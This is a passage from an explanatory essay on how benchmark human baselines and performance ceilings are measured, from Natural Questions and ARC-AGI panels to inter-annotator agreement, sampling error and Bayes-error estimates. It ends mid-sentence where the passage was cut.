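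The super-annotator for Natural Questions avoids this problem because its answer is fixed before anyone compares it with the key, and the key is a sample of five annotations like those in the test set. Kwiatkowski and colleagues generally recommend keeping the key typical of the real test and estimating the average score that a good policy would get.

### The human panels for ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks whose human scores show how much a label can leave out about what was measured. In the first two versions, a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

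*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people took the first version's 100 private tasks, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every task. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited more than 900 crowdworkers to attempt the 400 public evaluation tasks. They gave each person five tasks and allowed three attempts per task. About ten people tried each task.

| ARC-AGI-1 tasks | People | Average | Solved by anyone |
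|---|---|---|---|
| 100 private | Two testers | 97.5% | 100% |
| 400 public, two attempts | About ten crowdworkers per task | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| 400 public, three attempts | About ten crowdworkers per task | 64.2% | 98.8% |

The union scores are almost the same, even though the averages are far apart. LeGris and colleagues label their union figure "best", although no individual had that score. Their data could not identify a best participant, because about a third of the participants solved every evaluation task they tried and nobody tried more than five.

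They also defend using both figures. They write that the average shows how a paid internet worker typically does at a given rate of pay, and that it could change with better incentives or different people. They treat the union as evidence of competence, meaning what people can do in principle. This is a good argument for using the union to show that the puzzles are solvable, but a weaker one for making it the score a single system must reach, since the 98.8% combines up to three attempts by each of ten people.

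The average is also uncertain because many participants dropped out. Counting all missing tasks as failures would lower it to 55.9%, and counting them as successes would raise it to 68.9%.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI competitions, published two human rows when it launched the second version. In its launch post, ARC Prize (2025) listed these scores:

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
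|---|---|---|
| Human panel (at least 2 humans) | 98% | 100% |
| Human panel (average) | 64.2% | 60% |

The two columns do not measure the same thing. According to the post, all scores allow two attempts, but 64.2% is the average that LeGris and colleagues found after three attempts. The source of the 98% is unclear. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes it to be the score of one of the two original testers. A note under ARC Prize's table refers to the public tasks instead, which suggests that the number comes from the crowdworker study. The number has no obvious connection with "at least 2 humans" in either case.

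The 100% for ARC-AGI-2 follows from how the researchers chose the tasks. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested candidate tasks on 407 members of the public, who earned $115–150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each task they solved. Two to ten people tried each task in the final benchmark. The researchers kept a task only if at least two people solved all or part of it within two attempts, so the figure would be 100% whatever the participants' ability.

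Passing the filter shows that a task is solvable, but a very hard task can pass by luck. If only one person in nine could solve a task, a group of nine would still have a 26% chance of including two or more people who could. The filter also does not require any one person to solve every task.

Published figures for the average human score on ARC-AGI-2 differ. The launch post gave 60%. An early version of *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that the average test-taker solved 66% of the tasks they attempted, and that on average 75% of the people who attempted a test grid solved it. By January 2026, Chollet and colleagues instead described 66% as the success rate over all attempts at test grids and 75% as the rate after averaging by task.

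The LessWrong post gives a lower estimate, at most 53%, for the 120 semi-private tasks on which ARC Prize ranks AI systems. On average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each task solved it. The post suggests that the 75% figure is higher because it includes the easier public training tasks. The 53% estimate is approximate because it relies on numbers read from a chart and on an average number of participants.

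ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organization changed the human baseline for this later version from the second-best player on each level to the median player. On ARC-AGI-2, the choice of baseline determined whether Google's Gemini Deep Think scored above or below humans. Its 85% was 15 points below the panel's 100% but 25 points above the panel's average.

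## What headroom is taken to mean

Headroom is the ceiling minus the best model's score. If C is the ceiling and M is the model's score:

headroom = C − M

Researchers also describe progress as the share of the gap that models have closed. This measure needs a starting point, B, which is usually the score of a system from the benchmark's launch:

share of gap closed = (M − B) ÷ (C − B)

Suppose the ceiling is 90, the first system scored 50 and the newest scores 70. The headroom is 20 points, and models have closed half of the original 40-point gap. If researchers then lower the ceiling to 75, the headroom falls to 5 points and the share closed rises to 80%, although the model is the same.

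### Natural Questions from 2019 to 2021

For Natural Questions, C could be either the single annotator's F1 (73.4 on long answers and 57.5 on short ones) or the super-annotator's (87.2 and 75.7). In the original paper, the baseline that did best on long answers combined two older models, one to pick the paragraph and one to find the short answer inside it. It scored 54.8 on long answers and 31.4 on short ones, which left 32.4 and 44.3 points of headroom below the super-annotator.

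Kwiatkowski and colleagues wrote that there was "a great deal of headroom" in both tasks. They called an easier exercise "far from being solved". In that exercise, the system is given the right paragraph and told that it contains a short answer. Their evidence was the gap between the system's score and that of the super-annotator, which had to do the full task without that help. The super-annotator would probably have scored higher with the same help, so the gap on the easier exercise was probably larger than the one they reported.

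They also judged other benchmarks by their headroom. They wrote that "harder challenges are needed" because systems already outperformed people on SQuAD, and that NarrativeQA, a reading test on which systems barely beat a random baseline, "may just be too hard".

In January 2019, three of the dataset's creators tested BERT, a language model that Google had trained on large amounts of text. As Alberti, Lee and Collins (2019) reported in *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions*, it scored 64.7 on long answers and 52.7 on short ones. The shares of the gap closed were:

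- long answers: (64.7 − 54.8) ÷ (87.2 − 54.8) = 0.31
- short answers: (52.7 − 31.4) ÷ (75.7 − 31.4) = 0.48

Alberti and colleagues rounded these to 30% and 50%. The second figure depends on the choice of B, because another of the original baselines had scored 35.7 on short answers. Measured from that score, BERT closed 42.5% of the gap. BERT left 22.5 points of headroom on long answers and 23 on short answers, compared with 2.5 on SQuAD 2.0 and 6 on CoQA, which tests conversational questions. Alberti and colleagues concluded that Natural Questions was "still far from being solved" and suggested that it might be a good benchmark for the field to focus on.

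Ten months later, *RikiNet* (Liu, Gong et al., 2020) reported the first single model to outperform "the single human performance" on both tasks. The model, submitted in November 2019, scored 74.3 and 57.9 on the test set, which was 0.9 and 0.4 points above the single annotator but 12.9 and 17.8 points below the super-annotator. It had closed 105% and 102% of the gap to the single annotator, and 60% of the gap to the super-annotator on both tasks.

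RikiNet leads on long answers because it found more of the required answers than the annotator did (recall of 74.4 against 67.6), although a larger share of its answers were wrong under the scoring rule (precision of 74.2 against 80.4).

Later systems closed more of the headroom. *No Answer is Better Than Wrong Answer* (Wang, Shou and colleagues, 2020) introduced ReflectionNet, in which a second model estimates whether the first model's answer is right. *Poolingformer* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) changed how a model handles long documents. The best entries from both papers were ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models. In the table, headroom is the gap between a system's score and the super-annotator's, and the share closed is the fraction of the gap between the two-part baseline and the super-annotator that the system has closed.

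| System | Long F1 | Headroom | Closed | Short F1 | Headroom | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part baseline (development set) | 54.8 | 32.4 | 0% | 31.4 | 44.3 | 0% |
| BERT, January 2019 (development set) | 64.7 | 22.5 | 31% | 52.7 | 23.0 | 48% |
| RikiNet, November 2019 (test set) | 74.3 | 12.9 | 60% | 57.9 | 17.8 | 60% |
| RikiNet ensemble, November 2019 (test set) | 76.1 | 11.1 | 66% | 61.3 | 14.4 | 67% |
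| ReflectionNet ensemble, May 2020 (test set) | 77.2 | 10.0 | 69% | 64.1 | 11.6 | 74% |
| Poolingformer ensemble, 2021 (test set) | 79.8 | 7.4 | 77% | 61.6 | 14.1 | 68% |

*A Quantitative Review on Language Model Efficiency Research* (2023) still listed Poolingformer as the best system on long answers and ReflectionNet as the best on short ones. By those figures, progress on the original task stopped 7.4 points below the ceiling on long answers and 11.6 points below it on short ones.

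Researchers still use the questions, but mostly for other purposes. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) trains search agents, which look up their own sources, on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, then tests them on 1,000 questions from each, scored by exact match. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) studies what language models can recall, and takes 250 of its 1,500 questions from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions that supplies no Wikipedia page. The super-annotator's scores are not a ceiling for a search agent, because the agent does a different task and is scored by a different rule.

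### Sampling error in human scores

People who score 90% on 100 items might have scored 87% or 93% on another 100 items of the same kind. The standard error measures this chance variation. For items that are simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

SE = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the score and n is the number of items. For 90% on 100 items, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100), or 3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 84% to 96%. A model that scores 93% has therefore not clearly beaten these people.

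| Items | Standard error at 90% | At 70% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Many human scores belong in the first two rows. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), the human score for MultiRC, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, comes from 166 instances. *EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark of short video clips, tested three people on 320 of its 3,014 items. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, says small samples often make human baselines noisy. It asks developers to report at least the number of participants and their qualifications.

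The formula can make a human score look more precise than it is. It assumes the items are independent, but reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a reader who misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. When Miller accounted for this on DROP, a reading test with 588 passages, the standard error of a model's score tripled from 0.44 to 1.34. The formula also works badly for small samples, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows. For a person who gets 98 of 100 items right, the formula gives an interval that extends to 100.7%.

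The formula also does not account for which people were chosen. If individuals' true scores typically vary by 5 points around the average, the mean score of five people has a standard error of about 2.2 points from that variation alone. Giving the same five people more items would not reduce this error.

RikiNet's lead over one annotator was much smaller than the sampling error. The annotator's score comes from only 302 questions. The formula above does not apply directly, because F1 on Natural Questions pools the answers to all questions, but the published precision and recall allow a rough estimate. If half of the questions need a long answer, about a third need a short one, and each question counts one annotator's response, the annotator's standard error is about 3 points on long answers and between 4 and 5 on short ones. RikiNet's standard error, from 7,842 test questions, is under 1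 point.

For the difference between two independent scores, the standard errors combine as follows:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The 95% interval around RikiNet's 0.9-point lead therefore extends roughly 6 points either way, and the interval around its 0.4-point lead roughly 9, so neither lead is distinguishable from zero. On the development set the leads were even smaller, at 0.5 and 0.2 points. Pan, Chakravarti and colleagues (2019) found in *Frustratingly Easy Natural Question Answering* that slight changes to the learning rate in training could move F1 by a couple of points, more than any of these leads.

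Researchers could reduce the error by scoring RikiNet on the annotator's 302 questions and comparing the two question by question, since both would tend to get the same questions wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error of the difference would still be about 3 points. Researchers would need at least about 15,000 questions, nearly twice as many as the test set contains, to distinguish a 0.9-point lead from zero.

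The gap to the super-annotator is much less likely to be due to sampling error. RikiNet's deficits of 12.9 and 17.8 points are each about five times their standard error, by the same rough method. Later systems' smallest gaps, 7.4 and 11.6 points, are each about three times their standard error.

Small amounts of headroom are hard to measure even when no human score is involved. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, note that a rise from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as a rise from 80% to 81%, but takes about a hundred times as much test data to detect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) concluded that two widely used datasets, MRPC and SST-2, were already too small to measure further progress by the best models.

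### From "no headroom" to "solved"

Pan and colleagues wrote that BERT and a similar model, XLNet, "have solved the tasks" in the two SQuAD datasets in less than a year, and that the field needed harder ones. To get from a matched human score to a solved task, a reader has to accept four premises:

1. The human figure is the highest attainable score.
2. The points that the model still misses are its own mistakes and not faults in the answer key.
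3. People and models took the same test on the same terms.
4. A high score on this set of items means that the model has mastered the task.

Bowman and Dahl acknowledge that the true maximum cannot be measured, but they argue that once systems have passed serious estimates of human performance, there is "no reason to expect there to be much more headroom". Natural Questions is a counterexample, because the best scores rose by another 5.5 points on long answers and 6.2 on short ones after RikiNet matched a carefully measured single annotator.

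A faulty answer key can hide a large difference between people and models. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 of 100 items. A person who answers every item correctly scores 90. A model that gives the key's wrong answer on those 10 items, and the right answer on 80 of the others, also scores 90. The scores show no headroom, even though the model made 20 mistakes and the person made none. Such faults occur in practice. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) reused 1,679 questions from a dataset built on Natural Questions, and had to correct 73 wrong or outdated answers and add 56 missing ones.

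Natural Questions also scored systems differently from single annotators. A system attaches a confidence score to each answer, and only answers above a threshold count. Wang and colleagues, who developed ReflectionNet, explain that the official scoring script chooses the threshold that gives the system its highest F1. The single annotators had no such adjustment and decided for themselves whether each page answered the question.

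Some mismatches between how people and models are scored are easy to fix. In *MeeQA*, a 2023 test on meeting transcripts, people had one fewer reference answer to match than models did. It therefore scores each model with one reference answer left out, repeats this for each answer, and averages the results.

The fourth premise concerns the difference between a benchmark and a task. For Bowman and Dahl, a task is a skill, such as answering questions about a text, and a benchmark is one attempt to measure it with particular data and a particular metric. They cite leading systems that failed simple tests of the skills their benchmarks were meant to measure. They also note that questions taken from a search engine are limited because people ask what they think the product can answer. A system that reached 87.2 on Natural Questions would have shown that it could handle those questions, but not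 necessarily the ones that users thought were too hard for Google.

### From "large headroom" to "hard task"

Conversely, researchers take a large gap to mean that a task is hard. This inference requires a ceiling that some system could reach, which is doubtful for HotpotQA's "upper bound". It also relies on the second and third premises, since a model can score badly because of the answer key or the test conditions.

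Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, checked how much of the gap on NQ-Open came from the models. They collected 12 systems' answers to 301 questions. Two of the researchers judged each answer without knowing which system had produced it, and a third settled their disagreements. For a question about a former name of Beijing, the key had "Peking", so exact match gave no credit for "Jicheng", which is also correct.

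| System | Exact match | Correct by human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% |

By exact match, InstructGPT, a general language model from OpenAI, was 66.1 points short of a perfect score when given examples. By human judgement it was 24.2 points short, so nearly two-thirds of the apparent headroom came from the answer key and the matching rule. It also moved from 19.3 points behind to 2.7 points ahead of EMDR², a system trained to find and read relevant passages, although a lead that small on 301 questions could be chance.

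The two InstructGPT rows show how much test conditions can affect a score. Adding 64 sample questions and answers to the prompt raised exact match by 21.3 points but human-judged accuracy by only 4.4. Without the samples, the model tended to write long statements, which rarely match a short reference answer word for word. The samples seem to have taught it mainly what an answer should look like, as practice questions probably did for the researchers who took SQuAD themselves.

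Researchers can also create headroom by keeping only items that a particular model gets wrong, a method called adversarial filtering. Bowman and Dahl object that this rewards models for making different mistakes rather than fewer. Suppose a model is right on 90% of all candidate items, and researchers build a benchmark from the other 10%. That model scores 0 on the benchmark. An equally accurate model that makes its mistakes independently of the first scores 90%.

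## Whether human agreement limits what a model can score

The first premise, that the human figure is the highest attainable score, usually rests on the claim that no model can agree with either of two annotators more often than they agree with each other. By this reasoning, if they agree on only 80% of the items, a model can agree with either of them on at most 80%. Course slides from UMass Amherst call this "the conventional view". Researchers have also applied it to how consistently one person labels the same items. In *Multi-center validation study of automated classification of pathological slowing* (2020), an expert looking for abnormally slow brain waves gave repeated segments the same label 82% of the time. The researchers concluded that, in theory, a detector trained on that expert's labels could not do better.

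A more careful version of the claim, which was the basis for Gale and colleagues' 1992 ceiling, is that a model might keep improving past the level of human agreement, but its score would no longer show the improvement.

### The case for a ceiling

The best evidence for the claim comes from Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović's *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016). They had more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages, which annotators had labelled negative, neutral or positive. They trained classifiers on growing sets of these tweets, adding 10,000 at a time, and compared the classifiers' performance with the agreement between annotators. They measured both with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that penalises confusing positive with negative more than confusing either with neutral.

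| Tweets | Agreement between annotators | Classifier | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.613 | 0.516 | Still improving at about 90,000 tweets |
| Polish | 0.571 | 0.536 | Peaked at 150,000 |
| Slovenian | 0.485 | 0.459 | Peaked at 70,000 |
| Bulgarian | 0.367 | 0.378 | Peaked at 40,000 |

The Polish and Slovenian classifiers levelled off just below the annotators' agreement, as the claim predicts. The Bulgarian and German classifiers did not fit the claim, and the German one scored above the annotators' agreement of 0.344 from the start. Mozetič and colleagues discounted such cases, arguing that agreement below 0.4 is too low to indicate how hard a task is. But a classifier for tweets about Dow Jones shares also slightly exceeded the annotators' agreement, which was 0.438. They pointed out that few of these tweets had two labels, and a later round of labelling raised agreement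 to 0.482.

Even the Polish and Slovenian plateaus are ambiguous. Both classifiers outscored the annotators on a second measure, based on F1. Five of the six types of classifier were variants of the support vector machine, so a plateau could reflect the limit of that method rather than of the labels.

The belief that human agreement limits a model's score has influenced which datasets researchers build. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) introduced *SimLex-999*, a test in which models rate how similar two words are. They mainly criticized older tests for confusing similarity with association, so that "coffee" and "cup" counted as more similar than "car" and "train". But they also argued that the older tests left models little room to improve. On one of them, WordSim-353, a model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.713 with the average human rating (1 means the same ranking, 0 no relation),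 while two annotators correlated with each other at only 0.611. Hill and colleagues observed that if human agreement was the limit, as the field assumed, the problem was close to being solved, although no model could yet produce a reliable dictionary or thesaurus.

On their new test, pairs of annotators correlated at 0.67, and models at the time scored well below that. Later models passed this ceiling too. The Cambridge Computer Laboratory's page about the dataset lists one at 0.76. According to the page, it may be fairer to compare models with a person's correlation with the average of all the other raters, which is 0.78. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports 0.771 from a language model's internal representations. That is about 0.10 above the human figure if a person is compared with one other rater, but about 0.01 below it if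 the person is compared with the average of the others.

### Why agreement is not a ceiling

Suppose two annotators are each right on 80% of a set of yes/no items and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A model that is right on every item agrees with each annotator 80% of the time, because each annotator is right on 80% of the items. This is 12 points higher than the annotators' agreement with each other, because a mistake by either annotator can make them disagree.

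The model doesn't need to be perfect. If it is right on a share m of the items, and its mistakes are independent of the annotator's, it agrees with the annotator at a rate of

0.8 × m + 0.2 × (1 − m) = 0.2 + 0.6 × m

This is more than 0.68 whenever m is more than 0.8, so any model that is more accurate than the annotators will agree with them more than they agree with each other. Each extra point of accuracy adds 0.6 points to the score, whether the score is above or below 68%. Noisy labels shrink the differences between models' scores and make them harder to detect, but they don't cap scores at the level of human agreement.

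### Systems that scored above agreement

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, tried to trace the origin of the claim that human agreement limits what a model can score. They and a professional literature search service found many papers that asserted it, some by prominent researchers, but none that cited a source. They then looked for counterexamples and found 20 systems, described in six papers, that scored higher than the annotators' agreement. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes, detecting lies in trial testimony and spotting misplaced stress in spoken German. The systems' median score was 0.836, and the median agreement was 0.75.

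Some of the 20 are weaker counterexamples than others, because the system's score and the agreement score are not always on the same scale. Most of the papers compare a system's F1 with an agreement score such as kappa. Boguslav and Cohen defend this by noting that kappa equals F1 when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is when annotators mark stretches of text. But chance agreement is high in lie detection, where there are only two possible answers. The annotators' kappa there was between 0.01 and 0.20, and even a poor system could have a higher F1.

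They also argued that the results were not noise because scores and agreement rose together across the 20 systems, with a rank correlation of 0.807. This argument is weak because easy tasks tend to produce both high agreement and high scores, so the correlation would appear even if each system's lead over the annotators were due to luck. The correlation does support a more modest use of agreement, as an indicator of how hard a task is rather than an upper bound on scores. *SemClinBr*, a collection of annotated Portuguese clinical notes, quotes this view from an earlier group.

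Simulations avoid the problem of mismatched scales. In the first experiment by Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, two artificial annotators sorted items into two classes. Each item had a number attached, and the higher the number, the more likely an annotator was to answer "yes". The experiment had four steps:

1. Have each annotator label a different half of 1,000 training items.
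2. Train a simple statistical model on the combined labels.
3. Have both annotators and the model label the same 100 test items.
4. Compare the model with each annotator, and the annotators with each other.

Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. Kappa was also higher for the model, at about 0.35 compared with 0.16 between the annotators. Both annotators followed the same rule, so they could equally be one person labelling the test items twice. The result therefore also contradicts the claim that a detector's score cannot exceed an expert's agreement with his or her own earlier labels.

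These annotators were unusually erratic, so in a second experiment Richie and colleagues varied how consistent the annotators were, how far their standards differed, how much of the information they used was hidden from the model, and whether the model's own answers had random noise. The model scored higher in 46 of the 54 combinations. It also scored higher under conditions the researchers considered realistic, in which the annotators had a kappa of 0.61 and slightly different standards, and the model lacked a little of their information.

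In all eight combinations where the model lost, the annotators used information that the model did not have. In seven of the eight, the model's answers were also noisy. Differences between the annotators' standards helped the model, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

The simulations suggest why human agreement seemed for so long to limit what a model could score. Older language systems failed to capture much of what their annotators could see, so most scored below human agreement, and people assumed that all models had to. The simulations cannot show how often real models will score above human agreement, because the simulated model had nearly the right form from the start.

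### A plateau that was mistaken for a ceiling

Research on electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity, shows how serious the mistake can be. TUAB, a dataset from Temple University Hospital, tests whether systems can sort EEGs into normal and abnormal. *Machine-Learning-Based Diagnostics of EEG Pathology* (2020) compared a wide range of methods, all of which classified 81–86% of the recordings correctly. Studies of human readers had reported agreement of 86–88%, so the researchers suggested that the systems might be close to the theoretical optimum, although they allowed that the optimum could be higher. *Amplifying Pathological Detection in EEG Signaling Pathways through Cross-Dataset Transfer Learning* (2023) offers a similar explanation for a plateau at around 80%.

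The agreement figures were a poor basis for setting a limit on model scores. According to *Scope and Arbitration in Machine Learning Clinical EEG Classification* (2023), they came from the ratings of only two neurologists, and a broader study had since found agreement of 82–86%.

Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues (2024), in *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification*, then raised the best accuracy on TUAB from 89.8% to 99.0%. The plateau had come from a design choice that most earlier systems shared. They cut each recording into short windows, labelled every window of an abnormal recording "abnormal", and averaged the outputs, which could hide a brief abnormality. Zhu and colleagues instead trained a second model to combine the outputs, which raised one existing network's accuracy from 85.3% to 99.0%.

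They attribute the high score to how the labels were made. A panel of readers agreed on each label, and the curators had chosen recordings that suited the task. A model only has to learn the judgement of one consistent panel, so the rate at which two neurologists disagree about ordinary recordings is a poor guide to how high it can score on these labels.

On a larger and less selected set of recordings from the same hospital, the same approach reached about 87%. Zhu and colleagues took this to be near the ceiling because published agreement figures run from 82% to 88%. They may be right, since the labels in this set came from many clinicians' reports, but the same reasoning had just failed on TUAB.

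### The errors that no predictor can avoid

Scores do have a ceiling when annotators disagree. To find it, imagine a predictor that knows, for every item, how likely each label is to appear in the answer key. Its best strategy is to choose the most likely label each time. It still loses whenever the key has a different one, and the share of items on which this happens is called the Bayes error. If p(y) is the probability that the key has label y for a given item, then

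Bayes error = the average over all items of (1 − the largest p(y))

The ceiling for accuracy is 1 minus the Bayes error. Suppose 70% of annotators would label an item "yes" and the answer key records one annotator's answer. The best predictor always predicts "yes" and is right 70% of the time, while two annotators drawn at random agree on that item only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If the key instead records the majority vote of five annotators, "yes" wins 84% of the time, so the ceiling for that item rises to 84%.

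| Share who give the more popular answer | Two annotators agree | Best score against one annotator | Best score against a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

When scores are simple percentages, the rate at which two random annotators agree is a lower bound on the best possible predictor's score, not an upper bound as the conventional view holds. This is true for any number of labels. The chance that two random annotators agree on an item is the sum of the squares of the p(y). Replacing one factor in each square with the largest p(y) can't decrease the sum, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the result is the largest p(y), which is the best possible score on that item. The agreement rate and the best score are equal only when, on every item, annotators are unanimous or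 split evenly between the labels they use.

The Bayes error depends on who writes the answer key, what instructions they follow, and what information the predictor gets. It measures how predictable the key is, which is different from how often the key is right.

### Testing whether a model beats the average annotator

A model that exceeds human agreement might be more accurate than the annotators, but the true answers are often unknown. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, worked out what agreement alone can show about accuracy. They start from the fact that two annotators must agree whenever both are right. If one annotator being right makes it no less likely that another is, the chance that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. Agreement is therefore at least that product, and averaging over all pairs gives

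average annotator accuracy ≤ √(mean pairwise agreement)

For the two annotators who agree on 68% of items, the square root is 0.825, just above their true accuracy of 0.8.

The bound that Xu and colleagues prove is looser because it also includes each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always 1. With two annotators, the mean agreement becomes (1 + 1 + 0.68 + 0.68) ÷ 4, or 0.84, and the bound is 0.917. The figure of 0.825 comes from an approximation meant for large panels, which can fail for small ones. If one annotator is always right and the other is right 60% of the time, they agree on 60% of yes/no items. The approximation then puts their average accuracy at 0.775 at most, but it is actually 0.8.

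The model needs a bound in the other direction. Here the assumption is that when the answer key is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than the particular wrong answer in the key. If so, the model's score against the key cannot be higher than its true accuracy. To certify a model as better than the average annotator, researchers follow three steps:

1. Calculate the upper bound on the annotators' average accuracy from their agreement.
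2. Score the model against the annotators' combined labels, which gives a lower bound on its accuracy.
3. If the model's lower bound is higher than the annotators' upper bound, use the number of test items to calculate how confident one can be that the gap is not due to chance.

Xu and colleagues applied the test to film-review phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, with either two or five grades of sentiment, and to the sentence pairs of Bowman and colleagues.

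| Task | Proved bound for annotators | Approximate bound | Best model's score | Confidence, using the approximate bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, five grades | 0.790 | 0.660 | 0.591 | Not certified |
| Sentiment, two grades | 0.960 | 0.939 | 0.971 | 0.62 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.904 | 0.879 | 0.919 | 0.9999 |

The last result is less conclusive than it looks because it relies on the approximation with only five annotators per item. Using the proved bound of 0.904 in the same formula lowers the confidence to about 0.7.

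The assumption about the model is a bigger problem. A model trained on labels from the same kind of crowdworkers may learn their habitual mistakes, and would then tend to make the same errors as the answer key. Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on pictures of coloured shapes, where a rule gives the right answer, and both held. But only 100 of those pictures had human labels, and the models were trained on several hundred others, so they could not have learned the annotators' errors. They recommend collecting a small set of reliably correct labels to check the assumptions on each new task. Without such a set, the certificate for sentence pairs shows that the model predicts the crowd's verdict very well, but not whether it is right more often than the annotators.

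### Estimating the ceiling from disagreement

If researchers knew every item's p(y), they could calculate the Bayes error directly. In practice they have only a handful of labels per item, so they must estimate the error, and the estimates can differ greatly.

Foley (2018), in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, simulated annotators on 343 web pages that people had graded for controversy. The measure was AUC, the chance that a system ranks a randomly chosen controversial page above a randomly chosen uncontroversial one. Each simulation made different assumptions about how people disagree. The median score of a simulated human ranged from 0.639, when every label had the same chance of being wrong, to 0.890, when the simulated person drew one of the page's actual labels and the answer key was the average of those labels.

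The best published system had scored 0.856. Foley concluded that the dataset was exhausted and that nobody should believe a higher score without more labels. The simulations do not quite support this, because under the most favourable assumptions 95% of the simulated scores were above 0.862, which left the system some room to improve. Foley's concern is still reasonable, because on a small dataset a system that outscores a realistic human may only have fitted the noise in the labels.

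Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied the problem on GoEmotions, a dataset of short texts labelled with emotions by about three people each. With so few labels, treating the observed share of each label as its true share makes items look more predictable than they are. If annotators in general are evenly split between two labels, the true Bayes error is 0.5. But three annotators will all agree a quarter of the time, giving an estimated error of 0, and will split two to one otherwise, giving an estimate of one-third. The average estimate is 0.25, half the true value.

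Careless labels push the estimate the other way, since they look like real disagreement. Correcting for both problems requires assumptions that affect the answer. With the emotions grouped into seven categories, two standard methods put the Bayes error at 0.258 and 0.391. The classifier being tested had an error of 0.388, so it could still improve a great deal according to the first estimate but was already slightly better than the best possible predictor according to the second.

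Estimates of the share of the classifier's error that no model could avoid ranged from 38% to 103% across all the methods. Inoshita treats values above 100% as a sign of a problem with the estimate, rather than as evidence of superhuman performance. The only conclusion that held in every check was that at least about 33% of the error is unavoidable.

Three of the four specially trained classifiers in the study had almost the same error, and a larger one did no better than the smaller ones. Inoshita reads this as a sign that they had reached the ceiling. The history of TUAB is a reason for caution, since similar systems can stop improving at about the same score for other reasons. The only general-purpose language model in the comparison, GPT-4o-mini, is small and did worst.

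Other recent methods estimate the Bayes error directly, without measuring agreement. Inoshita describes one by Ishida and colleagues (2023) for tasks with two labels, which averages the probability of the less likely label across items. Ushio and colleagues (2026) extended the method to estimated probabilities and showed that it is not enough for those probabilities to be well calibrated, meaning that labels given a 70% chance are right 70% of the time. When Inoshita tried both methods on GoEmotions, with one yes/no question per emotion, each gave a Bayes error of 0.027. A version corrected for the small number of annotators gave 0.037, and the highest estimate was 0.112. Direct methods therefore need good probabilities, which three annotators per item do not provide.

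### What a super-annotator's score bounds

A super-annotator is also limited by having too few votes. Suppose 60% of all annotators would answer "yes" to an item, and the answer key contains one new annotator's answer. The best possible predictor answers "yes" and scores 0.60 on average. A panel's majority vote will sometimes be "no" by chance, and it then scores only 0.40 on average.

| Voters on the panel | Chance that the panel says "yes" | Expected score |
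|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.520 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 0.569 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.600 |

A finite panel's expected score is therefore a lower bound on the ceiling, although papers usually present it as an upper bound. A model can exceed the panel's score if it estimates the share of annotators who would give each answer better than the panel's votes do. Kwiatkowski and colleagues argue that a model can beat a single annotator by learning from many similar questions, and the same argument applies to their 20-vote super-annotator. Its scores of 87.2 and 75.7 are estimates of what a good policy can score, and a better policy could score higher. The best systems on the original task scored below both figures, so nobody has shown how much higher a model can score.

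The number of people behind the answer key matters too. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) concerns a model that predicts how safe a street looks to people. The highest correlation that any model could reach with the human ratings was 0.366 if each image had one rating, 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty. These figures fit a standard formula, in which r is the correlation between two people's ratings and k is the number of ratings averaged for each image:

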